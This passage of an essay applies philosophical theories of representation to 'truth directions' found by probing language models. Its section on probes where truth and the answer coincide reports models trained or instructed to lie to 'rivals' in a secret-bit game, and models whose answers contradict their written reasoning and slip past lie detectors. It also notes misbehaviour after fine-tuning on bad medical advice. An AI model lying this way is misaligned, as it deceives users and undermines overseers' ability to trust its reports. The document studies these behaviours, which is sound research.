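We don't know how far such clear cases extend. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of their remaining weights can be interpreted individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. But Gao and colleagues connected a sparse model to an ordinary one, and changing the quotation signal in the sparse model made the ordinary model much more likely to output the other quotation mark.

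### Describing a feature by what it leads to

Researchers can also describe a direction by its average effect on what the model says. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this for Anthropic's Claude models with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer they calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the residual stream at that layer and h_final is the final vector at the same token or a later one. The matrix J shows how a small change in h would change the final vector, averaged over a thousand prompts. Applying the unembedding to Jh then gives a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

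The vectors for these words form the part of the model's activity that it can readily put into words. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps like this produced the intended answer 54% to 70% of the time, depending on the model.

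This subspace is a small part of the activations. When the team built a probe for an unspoken step such as "China", the verbalisable part accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance. Yet exchanging that part changed 61% of the answers, while exchanging the rest changed 28%. When the team held the verbalisable part fixed, exchanging the rest changed only 6%, so most of its effect had passed through the verbalisable part.

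Many components seem to read from this subspace. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify vectors in it up to about ten times as much as random directions, and a small group of heads copies them between tokens. Removing the top 1% of these heads cut the rate at which a model reported a concept planted in its activations from 54% to 9%. It changed the model's next-token predictions at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for removing random heads.

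The lens can miss a direction's effects because it averages them. If a direction makes "Yes" more likely after half of all questions and less likely by the same amount after the other half, its average effect is zero, even though many components may be reading it. The lens also covers only concepts named by a single token.

### What post-training does to the readers

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked whether post-training changes what a model represents or how the model uses what it represents to answer. He compared six open base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) with their post-trained versions. One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

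Laubrock measured how well probes and answers separated true from false with

d′ = √2 × z(score)

where the score is the same one as before, with 0.5 for guessing, and z converts it to units of the normal distribution. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, a score of 0.76 gives about 1, and the highest possible value with his 748 pairs was 4.54. A negative value means that the model leaned more towards "True" for false statements than for true ones.

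| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes scored perfectly in every base model, but four of those models made little or poor use of the information when answering. Post-training fixed their answers, while the probes' scores stayed at or near the maximum. The Gemma results are less certain because the base versions gave "True" and "False" less than a third of the total probability.

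To locate the repair, Laubrock used model stitching, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi had applied to image networks in 2015. He joined the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. In Apertus, a hybrid with 8 base layers at the bottom and fine-tuned layers above still answered very well, with a d′ of 4.15. The d′ fell to 1.33 with 12 base layers and to −0.94 with 16. The weights responsible for the repair were therefore mostly in layers 9 to 16 of 32. OLMo 2 gave a similar result.

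Laubrock then swapped activations between the base and fine-tuned versions at particular tokens. In all four models he traced, the activations at the tokens after the statement carried the improvement from fine-tuning, from about the middle of the network onward. In Apertus, replacing the base model's layer 16 activations at these tokens with the fine-tuned ones raised its d′ from −0.87 to 4.15.

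The models differed below the middle layers. In OLMo 2, the fine-tuned states of the statement itself transferred 82% of the repair at layer 12, although everything above them came from the base model, so the base model's upper layers could evidently use a better encoding once they received one. The corresponding peaks were 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. Fine-tuning therefore mainly changed the statement's states in OLMo 2 and what happened at the positions that read them in Apertus. These exchanges show where the difference is at a given layer, but they don't identify which heads read the statement.

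Laubrock's title describes the truth of these statements as represented but misread. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, the base models may not have represented it at all. If nothing in base Apertus relied on the direction the probe found, the direction carried information without representing anything, and post-training gave it content by giving it a use. The direction could have had content before post-training if the model used it for something else, such as predicting how a text continues after a false sentence, but Laubrock didn't test this.

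The base models may also have relied on a different state. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on simple statements ranked negated ones backwards, as if it tracked whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". Laubrock didn't check whether the answers followed the probe's direction statement by statement.

In his other main task, models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the texts well, with median d′ values between 1.35 and 3.70, although simple word counts did so too. The models' answers were often near or below chance, and on this task post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average. In the two models he traced, the states after the text again carried the change from the middle layers onward. The text's own states contributed in the lower layers of Apertus but not in OLMo 2.

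Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of these two models and found thousands of true-or-false questions but no questions about authorship. To test whether authorship examples matter, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. The model's d′ on new articles from the same source rose to 4.28, compared with 0.13 when the labels were random. The results of probes on the texts themselves hardly changed.

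This resembles Dretske's animal, which already had a state that indicated the peanut before learning connected that state to reaching. But on short chat messages, the model trained on correct news labels scored −0.58, because the features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chats. Its answers to individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a probe for AI-written news. Shea's example of the green meat and the green leaves has the same structure, except that here the learner was unlucky, because the correlation it learned from news didn't hold for chats.

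### Many readers with different jobs

Several components may read the same truth direction and respond to it differently. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found such a case in 22 models. He prefilled a model's answer to one question, such as "Is chess a sport?", with "Yes" or "No" and measured how this shifted its answer to another question about chess. In every model, removing a single direction eliminated at least 83% of the effect.

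The components that read the direction varied much more than the direction itself. Ten heads accounted for the whole effect in small models, but only 28–40% of it in models with 70 billion parameters or more. After instruction tuning, the effect was reversed for more questions. In one Qwen3 model, a "Yes" to the first question pushed the second answer towards "Yes" for 12% of question pairs when the system prompt described an opinion survey, and for 81% when it described a helpful assistant.

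Components that read a feature can respond in opposite ways to the same content. For example, a person who has said that chess is a sport has reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby and to agree that it is competitive. Both responses can depend on the same fact about what the person said. A consumer-based theory has a problem only if the components' past successes depended on different facts.

A feature's content can be clearer when several components read it. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". If the vector had only led to "Paris", it might have meant that "Paris" comes next, but a vector that means the prompt is about France explains all three uses. The evidence is patchy, since the same kind of swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials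 across countries, months, animals and numbers.

Other processes may not use the state at all. When Gurnee's team replaced "Spanish" with "French" while a model processed a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. An experimenter who tested only the continuation would have concluded that nothing reads the vector. A truth direction could likewise affect how a model judges a statement without affecting how it continues a text.

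### Backup components

Removing a reader can also leave the answer unchanged because another component takes over. In the GPT-2 circuit, "backup name mover" heads become active only when researchers disable the usual name movers. Suppose a name mover adds 6 points to the right answer's score, and its backup adds 5 once the name mover is gone. The score falls by only 1 point, so the name mover seems unimportant even though it normally contributes nearly all of the score.

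Researchers can avoid this problem by holding every later component at its normal activation during the test, or by disabling the backups too. Disabling components can also change the result more than expected. When Armstrong disabled the ten most important heads in some of his models, the effect of the first answer reversed because the remaining heads had been counteracting it.

The backup problem concerns measurement more than content. People can live with one kidney, but both kidneys still have the function of filtering blood. Similarly, the usual name mover has its function because of what it did during training, whatever happens when someone disables it. It is less clear whether the backup has the function of taking over. It may, if training sometimes switched components off at random, as some methods do. Otherwise, its response to the damage could be an accident, in which case it would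 not be a consumer of the signal on Millikan's theory.

### The rest of the network as one consumer

It would be simpler to treat everything after a given layer as a single consumer, because we wouldn't have to work out which heads matter or what each one is for. Harding does this by using probes as stand-ins for the decoder. The decoder has a clear function because training rewarded its outputs, and it developed together with the layers below it.

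The rest of the network is too large a consumer to show what a particular state is for. Almost any activation that improves the output would have this same consumer, with the same function of predicting the next token or producing a good answer. The rest of the network can also attend to the original words, so it may get an answer right without using the direction in question. It also contains components that counteract the signal. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found that in 14 small models attention did more than the MLPs to build a truth direction, and that one layer after the direction was most readable, the MLPs' outputs opposed it.

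Shea can accept the large consumer because he asks only how a state contributes to the system's success. Millikan needs a smaller consumer, but a single head may be too small. In large models, dozens of heads can together read one signal, with none having a recognisable job alone. A group of heads would be a better candidate for the consumer if its members responded to the same signal and helped with the same tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives some reason to expect such groups, since it found that circuits for different tasks share mostly MLPs, while the attention heads are more specific to each task.

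Researchers would have to describe a group's job without assuming what the signal means, or the argument would be circular. They can do this for the head that closes strings, because anyone can check whether the closing mark matches the opening one. For a truth direction, they would need to find components that read it and whose success depends on whether a statement is true. Laubrock's experiments narrow that search to a range of layers and a few token positions.

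## What a truth direction represents in a text predictor

Suppose researchers found every attention head and MLP that reads a truth direction. They would still have to work out what the direction represents, because several contents agree with truth on simple statements like "Paris is in France". These contents differ from truth only in less ordinary cases:

| Possible content | A case where it differs from truth |
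| --- | --- |
| People widely believe the statement | "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false but popular |
| This writer would assert it | A believer in a flat Earth writes that the Earth is flat |
| It fits the context | "The children are wet" follows a made-up description of children in a pool |
| It is likely text | After "Paris is not in", the word "France" may be more likely than "Japan" |
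| The model is about to answer "true" | Someone has told the model to answer incorrectly |

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) list many more, such as "true and easy to verify online" and "true or asserted in textbooks". They doubt that better data could rule all of them out. To train a probe, researchers need statements they can label with confidence, which excludes debatable ones like "We are morally responsible for our choices." Truth, textbooks and popular opinion agree on most of the remaining statements. Even then, some labels are doubtful. One dataset included the claim that humans have five senses, which is popular but not clearly true.

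Logical consistency doesn't isolate truth either. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes without labels, by requiring the probabilities for a statement and its negation to add up to 1. But for any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1,

so "true and widely believed" meets the requirement as well as "true" does. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple facts and their negations, most of the probes just learned to detect negation, and they were right only 50% to 57% of the time.

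### What next-token training selects

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people write. Suppose many texts discuss a certain false claim, and 70% of them endorse it. When a writer is about to agree or disagree with the claim, a model that tracks endorsement gives agreement a probability of 0.7. A model that tracks truth, and expects writers to do the same, might give it 0.1. Their average losses in bits are:

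tracking endorsement: −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88

tracking truth: −0.7 log₂ 0.1 − 0.3 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 2.37

Training therefore favours tracking endorsement for this claim. If the claim were instead true and 90% of texts endorsed it, both models would predict 0.9 and have a loss of 0.47 bits, so training would favour neither. The models' losses differ only on popular errors. If these account for one claim in 50, the model that tracks truth has an extra loss of 0.03 bits per claim on average, so training exerts a small but constant pressure towards tracking endorsement.

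This calculation applies to the model's final prediction. A state in the middle of the model could still track truth if later layers corrected for popular errors, for example by combining "this is false" with "this is a common myth". Such a model would also reach a loss of 0.88 bits. The loss on popular errors therefore penalizes predictions that simply follow the truth, but it doesn't determine what each internal state tracks.

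### How tracking truth could help

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that tracking truth could help a model predict text. They are replying to critics who say that a system trained only to predict the next token can't be sensitive to whether its sentences are true. They point out that an investor who cares only about profit will make more of it if she has accurate beliefs about the firms she invests in. They don't claim that a model must track truth, since in some conditions evolution doesn't favour accurate beliefs, or any beliefs at all. They think whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

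*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tracking truth could help a model predict text because false statements tend to occur together. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. The paper tests this idea on small transformers.

Each of their training examples had a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct. Otherwise, both were random. A network that uses the first attribute to work out which kind of example it is reading can predict the second attribute better. If there are very many possible attributes, this saves up to

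H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits. The saving is 1 bit if half of the examples are correct, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The networks first memorised the correct attributes. Over a longer period, they developed a direction that separated correct attributes from incorrect ones, and their loss fell further. This history is good evidence that training selected the direction because it was useful.

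The way the direction worked was also visible in a simplified one-layer network. After an attribute appears, the residual stream contains the attribute the network has stored for that subject minus the one in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel and the vector becomes shorter. Normalisation then rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies whatever is left in the shorter vector, including the prediction of the next attribute. The network's stored associations therefore influence its prediction more when the text has matched them so far.

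This supports Levinstein and Herrmann's argument, because next-token training produced a direction that separates true from false, and the network uses it. But as Ravfogel and colleagues point out, "true" in this experiment means only "most frequent in the training data for this subject". If most texts named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the network would store Sydney as the capital, and "Canberra" would fall on the false side.

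How the network uses the direction also suggests a different content. Relying more on memory helped when the next attribute was the usual one, so on a consumer-based theory, the direction represents something like "this text gives the usual facts". This content is about the text's reliability, not about the statement the network has just read.

The simplified network developed the same direction even when every training example was correct. Separating true from false can't have helped it during that training, so on Millikan's and Shea's theories the separation would be a by-product.

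We also don't know how strongly false statements cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues cite news articles in which annotators had marked about 2% of events as certainly false. Two such events came from the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a merger fell through could also count as false.

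### Truth and likely text

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark made an early attempt to separate truth from likelihood. They trained a probe on text that ended in a likely or an unlikely token but made no factual claim. The probe transferred poorly to true and false statements. Negated statements are an especially useful test because a true one often ends in an unlikely word.

Levinstein and Herrmann's supervised probes did badly on negated statements. After training on affirmative statements about other subjects, they correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts but only 37% to 41% of the negated versions. Adding the affirmative facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to 60% at best.

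Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute these failures to the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones about the same topic. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any score above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard, but the trend still suggests that weaker models have no single truth direction that covers both kinds of statement.

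What a truth direction represents also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, meaning they nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds well.

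The direction seems at first to track only whether the city and the country belong together, as in two of Laubrock's base models. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with "not" accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, compared with 10% for a direction that doesn't reverse. The two were about equal by layer 12, where Bürger's team had looked, and after that the direction that doesn't reverse accounted for more.

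On a consumer-based theory, the backwards rankings need not be errors. If later layers combine the early state with the word "not" to compute whether the statement is true, the early state functions correctly when it indicates that Paris and France belong together. It would be a mistake to call it a truth direction and then count every negated statement as a misrepresentation.

Poulis and colleagues also tested arithmetic, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", and statements that require counting how many cities in a list are in a given country. Truth became readable much later for these than for simple facts about cities, and probes generalised less well as the number of steps grew. Hardly anyone has asserted or denied a particular sum of this kind, so a direction that tracks whether such sums are correct is unlikely to represent popular belief. But a direction found with simple facts about cities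 might represent only "this matches a stored fact".

### Truth and the surrounding text

A direction that represents truth should respond to evidence in a text and ignore everything else. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this with school science questions. One question is whether New York has its shortest day in December or June. The prompt first states that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during its winter, then proposes an answer.

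One probe on Llama-2-7B, trained on text without premises, assigned answers an average probability of 0.50 when no premises came first. The average rose to 0.78 when premises supported the answer and fell to 0.24 when they contradicted it, as it should for a truth direction. But unrelated premises and premises made of random characters moved the probability about as much as relevant ones did. Training the probe on text with premises reduced the effects of unrelated and random premises to just over half the effect of relevant ones.

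The team also changed the prompt to say that the true premises were incorrect. If the direction followed what the model had learned about the world, the probability of a supported answer should have stayed at 0.78. If it followed the text, the support should have disappeared and the probability should have fallen to 0.50 or less. The probability was 0.59, so the direction seems to have partly followed both. In later layers of another model, OLMo-7B, whether the text called a premise correct mattered more after instruction tuning.

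Schouten and colleagues then pushed the premises' activations towards "false" in Llama-2-13B. Answers that the premises supported also moved towards "false", by up to about ten percentage points, and answers that the premises contradicted moved towards "true". This is evidence of a consumer, since later processing used the state of one statement to assess another. For that consumer, the state's content is at least as plausibly "we can take this as given here" as "this is true". However, the team measured the effect along the same directions, so the result doesn't show that the model's answers changed.

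Some statements are neither supported nor contradicted by anything a model has read. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models on sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both places are invented. A probe with only two labels has to classify such a sentence as true or false, and often does so confidently. When the team used three labels, they found a separate signal for these sentences, and the signals for truth and falsehood weren't simple opposites. A low value on an ordinary truth direction may therefore mean "false" or only "unfamiliar".

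### Truth and what a character would say

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tried to separate truth from what a particular speaker would assert. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin in 1882. For each character, they collected false statements the character would have believed (such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether") and false statements the character would have rejected.

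A probe could tell these two groups apart with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). That alone is weak evidence, because random directions in such a large space are also nearly at right angles. The truth probe's average scores are more informative. They were +0.41 for statements that were true then and now, −1.10 for the period beliefs, and −0.97 for the other falsehoods. The truth direction evidently doesn't track what people believed in the past.

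When the model played a character, the truth scores of nearly all kinds of statement fell. A prompt describing the character lowered the scores of false beliefs from the character's period by 0.91 and those of other falsehoods by 1.88, so the character's opinions had some effect. But fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character moved the period beliefs only 5% of the way from the average score of a false statement to that of a true one. The model also defended only 14% of these beliefs when challenged.

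If the direction represented what the current speaker would assert, the aether statement should have moved much further towards "true" while the model was speaking as Darwin. But the experiment doesn't separate truth from present-day opinion, because people today also reject the aether. Researchers would need statements like the one about Sydney to separate the two.

### Probes trained where truth and the answer coincide

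A probe trained to detect truth can also end up detecting the answer a model is about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the truth and the required answer are always the same, so training a probe for each on these trials produces the same probe twice. With a rival, they are always opposite, so the probe's scores for detecting the truth and for detecting the required answer must add up to 1.

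A version of Gemma-2-9B was rewarded during training for lying to rivals. At its final layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still there, and the first probe had tracked the model's answer instead.

Probes like this don't always track the answer. Two probes trained on different prompts were tested on Llama-3.1-8B, which had been instructed to lie to rivals. Both were perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. So a perfect score on cases where two contents coincide doesn't show which one a direction will track where they differ. The same applies to a probe trained on facts about cities, because truth and popular belief almost always agree on those facts.

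The researcher also steered a Gemma model that had instructions to lie, pushing its activations along each direction at layer 32 of 42 and measuring how often it answered rivals truthfully when the bit was 1. Pushing along the direction from ally trials moved this rate between 16% and 93%. Surprisingly, pushing along the direction from both kinds of trial moved it only between 37% and 52%, even though that direction detects the truth much better. At layer 24, strong pushes along either direction controlled the answer completely.

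One explanation is that by layer 32 the model had mostly finished using the bit and was preparing its answer. The direction from ally trials would then be closer to a directive, in Millikan's sense, to answer 1. But each push had the same sign on every trial, so it could have favoured one answer without changing what the model represented about the bit.

The game is also much simpler than judging facts. Because the prompt states the bit, a probe might read a leftover copy of the prompt. In trials where the model instead had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe trained on both kinds of trial performed at chance up to layer 16 and became perfect only in later layers, so the model had evidently computed the bit.

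In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found a similar weakness in lie detectors by testing them on 13 models that say the opposite of what their written reasoning shows they believe. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that lied because a prompt gave them a reason to. Some of these detectors may partly track what a model is going to say. Training may also have moved the relevant directions.

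### Which condition explains success

On Millikan's theory, the content of a truth direction depends on which condition explains how its consumer did its job during training. Different consumers would give different answers:

| What the consumer does | When this helped during training | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts whether a writer will agree with a claim | When most such writers agreed | People widely accept the claim |
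| Decides how far to rely on memory for the rest of a text | When the rest gave the usual facts | This text is reliable |
| Assesses one statement in the light of another | When the context supported the first | We can take this as given here |
| Answers factual questions for an accurate judge | When the claim was true | The claim is true |
| Raises the score of the word "True" | When "True" was the correct output | Output "True" |

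Several of these consumers may use the same direction. If each relied on a different condition, the direction's content could differ for each, much as a hen's call both describes food and directs the chicks to it. Researchers haven't yet shown which of these jobs training selected the consumers to do.

On Shea's theory, what a feature represents depends on which of its correlations most directly explains the whole system's success. For a model that only predicts text, this favours what writers believe over what is true, and truth has the same role as the brightness of the lamp on Shea's workbench. The fact that Canberra is Australia's capital affects what people write only because people have learned it, so a correlation with that fact explains the model's success only through a correlation with what writers believe.

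A good reply to this argument is that writers differ, and a model might predict them best by combining what is true with how well informed each writer is. Suppose that in the 70% example, experts write 30% of the texts and always reject the false claim, while everyone else endorses it. A model whose state tracked only the overall rate of endorsement would have a loss of 0.88 bits. If it could recognise experts and tell that the claim was false, it would predict every writer correctly, and the loss would fall to zero.

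But a critic can say that the state represents what experts believe. To rule this out, we would need text that depends on a fact, but not through a writer's opinion, such as game records or the output of computer programs. Sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" don't meet this requirement.

Shea's practical test of strengthening one correlation at a time could help decide whether the direction represents truth, general opinion or expert opinion, but it would need many claims on which the three do not all agree.

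The philosopher Quentin Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model as a whole represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers construct by choosing training data and rewards. He compares models to maps. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon if someone uses it to find their way around Brussels, because norms for using the map determine what it represents. This doesn't settle what a truth direction represents, because users have norms for interpreting a model's output but not for using the activations at layer 12, which only later parts of the model take as input.

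### Whether post-training changes the content

An evolved structure can acquire a new function. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped them fly. A truth direction could likewise begin as a guide to what people write and later become a guide to accurate answers. Laubrock's experiments show that post-training can greatly improve a model's use of information that probes could already detect. If that training rewarded accuracy and thereby led later layers to rely on the direction, truth would explain those layers' success better than popular opinion would.

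Training can reward a state for tracking truth rather than popular opinion only if the two disagree on some training examples and the judge knows which answers are true. If every question is like "Is Paris in France?", where the popular answer is true, a state that tracks opinion leads to the same reward as one that tracks truth.

Training can also change which statements fall on the true side of a direction without changing what the direction represents. Sturgeon and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which makes a model misbehave far beyond medicine. False statements that denied or praised historical atrocities moved 28% of the way towards the average true statement. When challenged, the model defended 56% of its false claims across a range of subjects, and it often used them in later reasoning.

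The medical examples didn't reward the model for treating claims about atrocities as true, so on a historical theory that shift looks like a side effect. On that theory, if the direction represented truth before, the model now misrepresents those claims. One could instead say that the direction now represents what the altered model accepts. The fine-tuning also rotated the direction a long way, to a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original, so the direction in the altered model may be a partly new state with a new history.

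### Accepting an indeterminate content

A truth direction may have no single precise content. Bergman accepts this for the frog, and the case for it here is similar. If truth and expert opinion agreed wherever the direction made a difference during training, nothing in its history could determine which of the two it represents.

As with the frog, some errors would still be clear. A direction that ranks "Paris is in Japan" above "Paris is in France" is wrong whether it represents truth, popular belief or expert opinion. The experiments on negation and role-play also count against some of the contents on Levinstein and Herrmann's list, for particular models and layers.

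The drawback appears with popular errors such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". If the direction's content is indeterminate between truth and popular belief, there is no fact about whether a model that places this statement on the true side has misrepresented it. A researcher can still find out where the direction places popular errors, which anyone using it to detect falsehoods needs to know. But the researcher couldn't call a popular error on the true side a failure to represent truth, because on this view the model's training never set truth rather than popular belief as the standard.

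## Representations formed within a prompt

A model can form new internal states after its training has ended. Suppose someone tells it that a company has launched a phone called "strawberry" and then asks what a strawberry costs. To answer well, the model has to treat the word as the name of a phone, although it has never done so before and its weights haven't changed. It computes activations for this prompt and discards them when the conversation ends. No selection process has acted on these activations, so on Millikan's theory they seem unable to have a function, and therefore unable to represent the phone.

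Harding thinks it is unclear whether this ability, called in-context learning, counts as one of the processes that can stabilise a task function in Shea's sense. A prompt provides some feedback, because each new word shows whether the model's last prediction was right. But while the model reads, no process preserves a state for having led to a correct prediction. The case for stabilisation is stronger in a long conversation where a user marks answers as right or wrong and the model repeats the kind that earned approval, but most prompts are not like this.

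### How a new thing can have an old function

Millikan proposed an answer in 1984, and Roloff defends it against later critics in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. The usual example is a chameleon, whose skin contains a mechanism that rearranges pigments. Roloff assumes for the example that this mechanism evolved for camouflage, although it may also serve as a social signal. On that assumption, its function is to produce a colour that matches whatever the chameleon is sitting on, rather than any particular colour. Millikan calls this a relational proper function.

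Now suppose the chameleon sits on a branch with a green-brown pattern that no chameleon has ever met. The mechanism is supposed to produce that pattern, and the pattern is supposed to hide the chameleon, although neither has happened before. Millikan has a term for each part of this situation, and the same terms apply to a honeybee's dance:

| Term | Chameleon | Honeybee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relational function | Produce a colour that matches the background | Produce a dance that corresponds to the location of nectar, and send other bees there |
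| Adaptor | This branch | The nectar this bee has found |
| Adapted function | Produce this green-brown pattern | Produce this dance, and send the others southeast |
| Adapted device | The pattern on the skin | The dance |
| Derived function of the device | Hide the chameleon from predators | Send the others southeast, and so bring in nectar |

Roloff states exactly when a new item inherits a function from its producer. The item has an effect F2 as a derived proper function if and only if:

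1. The producer has both F1 and F2 as proper functions.
2. The producer performs F2 by first performing F1.
3. The producer made the item in a way that at least approximates the Normal explanation of how it performs F1.

For the chameleon, F1 is matching the branch and F2 is hiding from predators. The second condition keeps unrelated functions from being passed on. A duck's feathers keep it warm and afloat, but they don't do one by doing the other.

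Under the third condition, a belief can inherit its function even if something went wrong when it formed. A belief-forming mechanism produces true beliefs when it works Normally, so if it had to follow the Normal explanation completely, every belief would be true. The condition does not specify how closely the process must resemble the Normal one, which matters for very unusual prompts.

Truth directions need derived functions even without in-context learning. When a model processes a statement that nobody has written before, its activation along the truth direction is new, like a bee dance at 42.5 degrees. If earlier layers have the relational function of producing an activation that matches the truth of whatever statement is present, the new activation inherits the function of guiding later layers accordingly.

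Roloff points out that a producer can't pass on a function it doesn't have. In a language model, the producer is a circuit that formed during training, so a representation formed within a prompt can inherit a function from it only if training gave the circuit one. The circuit's own function may derive from gradient descent. Roloff's conditions allow this, because they don't require the producer to have its functions directly.

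### Whether derived functions are ad hoc

Critics of teleosemantics have long asked how people can think about microwave ovens or celebrities, which played no part in human evolution. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* (2019), answer that learning can create new functions directly. They imagine a rat among red things, which are edible, and blue things, which aren't. One connection in its brain makes it eat when it sees red, and another makes it eat when it sees blue. The brain keeps only the first connection because that one led to food, so on Garson's theory it now has the function of making the rat eat.

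Garson and Papineau accept that derived functions could cover most such cases, but find this explanation problematic. Garson objected more strongly in a book published the same year, arguing that Millikan first denies functions to everything that doesn't reproduce, then introduces a second kind of function to restore them. Roloff takes this as a charge that derived functions are ad hoc. Garson also doubts that derived functions extend very far, since a bee can vary the angle and length of its dance but can't use it to represent communism.

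Roloff replies that derived functions add nothing to the theory. If the pigment mechanism is supposed to match its background, and the background is green, then the mechanism is supposed to produce green. Anyone who accepts relational functions has already accepted this. Garson's theory needs the same vocabulary, since some things will persist because they match or track something else.

The bee's dance has a narrow relational function, which limits what it can represent. Humans may have a mechanism with a broader function, which is to form a concept of whatever they have just encountered, such as communism or democracy. When someone first hears about democracy, the new concept would inherit the function of collecting information about democracies. This reply is convincing only if such a mechanism exists. Anyone can propose a relational function broad enough to cover any content, so the proposal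 needs evidence about what the mechanism did when it was useful.

Garson and Papineau's alternative is less helpful for states formed within a prompt than it is for the rat. The rat's brain eliminated the connection that didn't lead to food. A model processing a prompt doesn't eliminate states that led to bad predictions, so no state outlasts another because of what it did. Even if persistence explains how the model's circuits got their functions during training, the states those circuits produce for one prompt still have to inherit their functions from the circuits.

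### A grid hidden in a list of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied an unusually clear case in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. A program then moved repeatedly from one word to a random neighbour and recorded each word it reached, producing sequences like "apple bird milk sand sun". They gave Llama-3.1-8B only the sequence. To continue it correctly, the model had to predict a neighbour of the last word.

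The team averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation. With enough text, the plot resembled the grid. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as expected for two fruits. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring.

To measure the change, Park and colleagues used a quantity called the Dirichlet energy:

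E = sum of |h_i − h_j|² over all pairs of neighbours i and j

Here h_i is the average vector for word i. If "apple" is at (0, 0) and its neighbour "bird" is at (3, 4), the pair contributes 25 to the energy, and moving "bird" to (0, 1) reduces that to 1. The energy in Llama fell as the sequence grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the reorganisation allows the model to do the task.

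The new arrangement doesn't always replace the old one. When the team put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the first two main directions still showed the ordinary order of the week, and the third and fourth showed the scrambled ring. With enough text, the model nevertheless followed the scrambled order.

Park and colleagues compare these results with brain scans of people who had seen similar random walks through a set of pictures. The scans showed a map-like structure in and around the hippocampus, the area in Shea's rat example. Llama's grid might therefore count as a map too, provided that the model uses it, as the rat uses its own.

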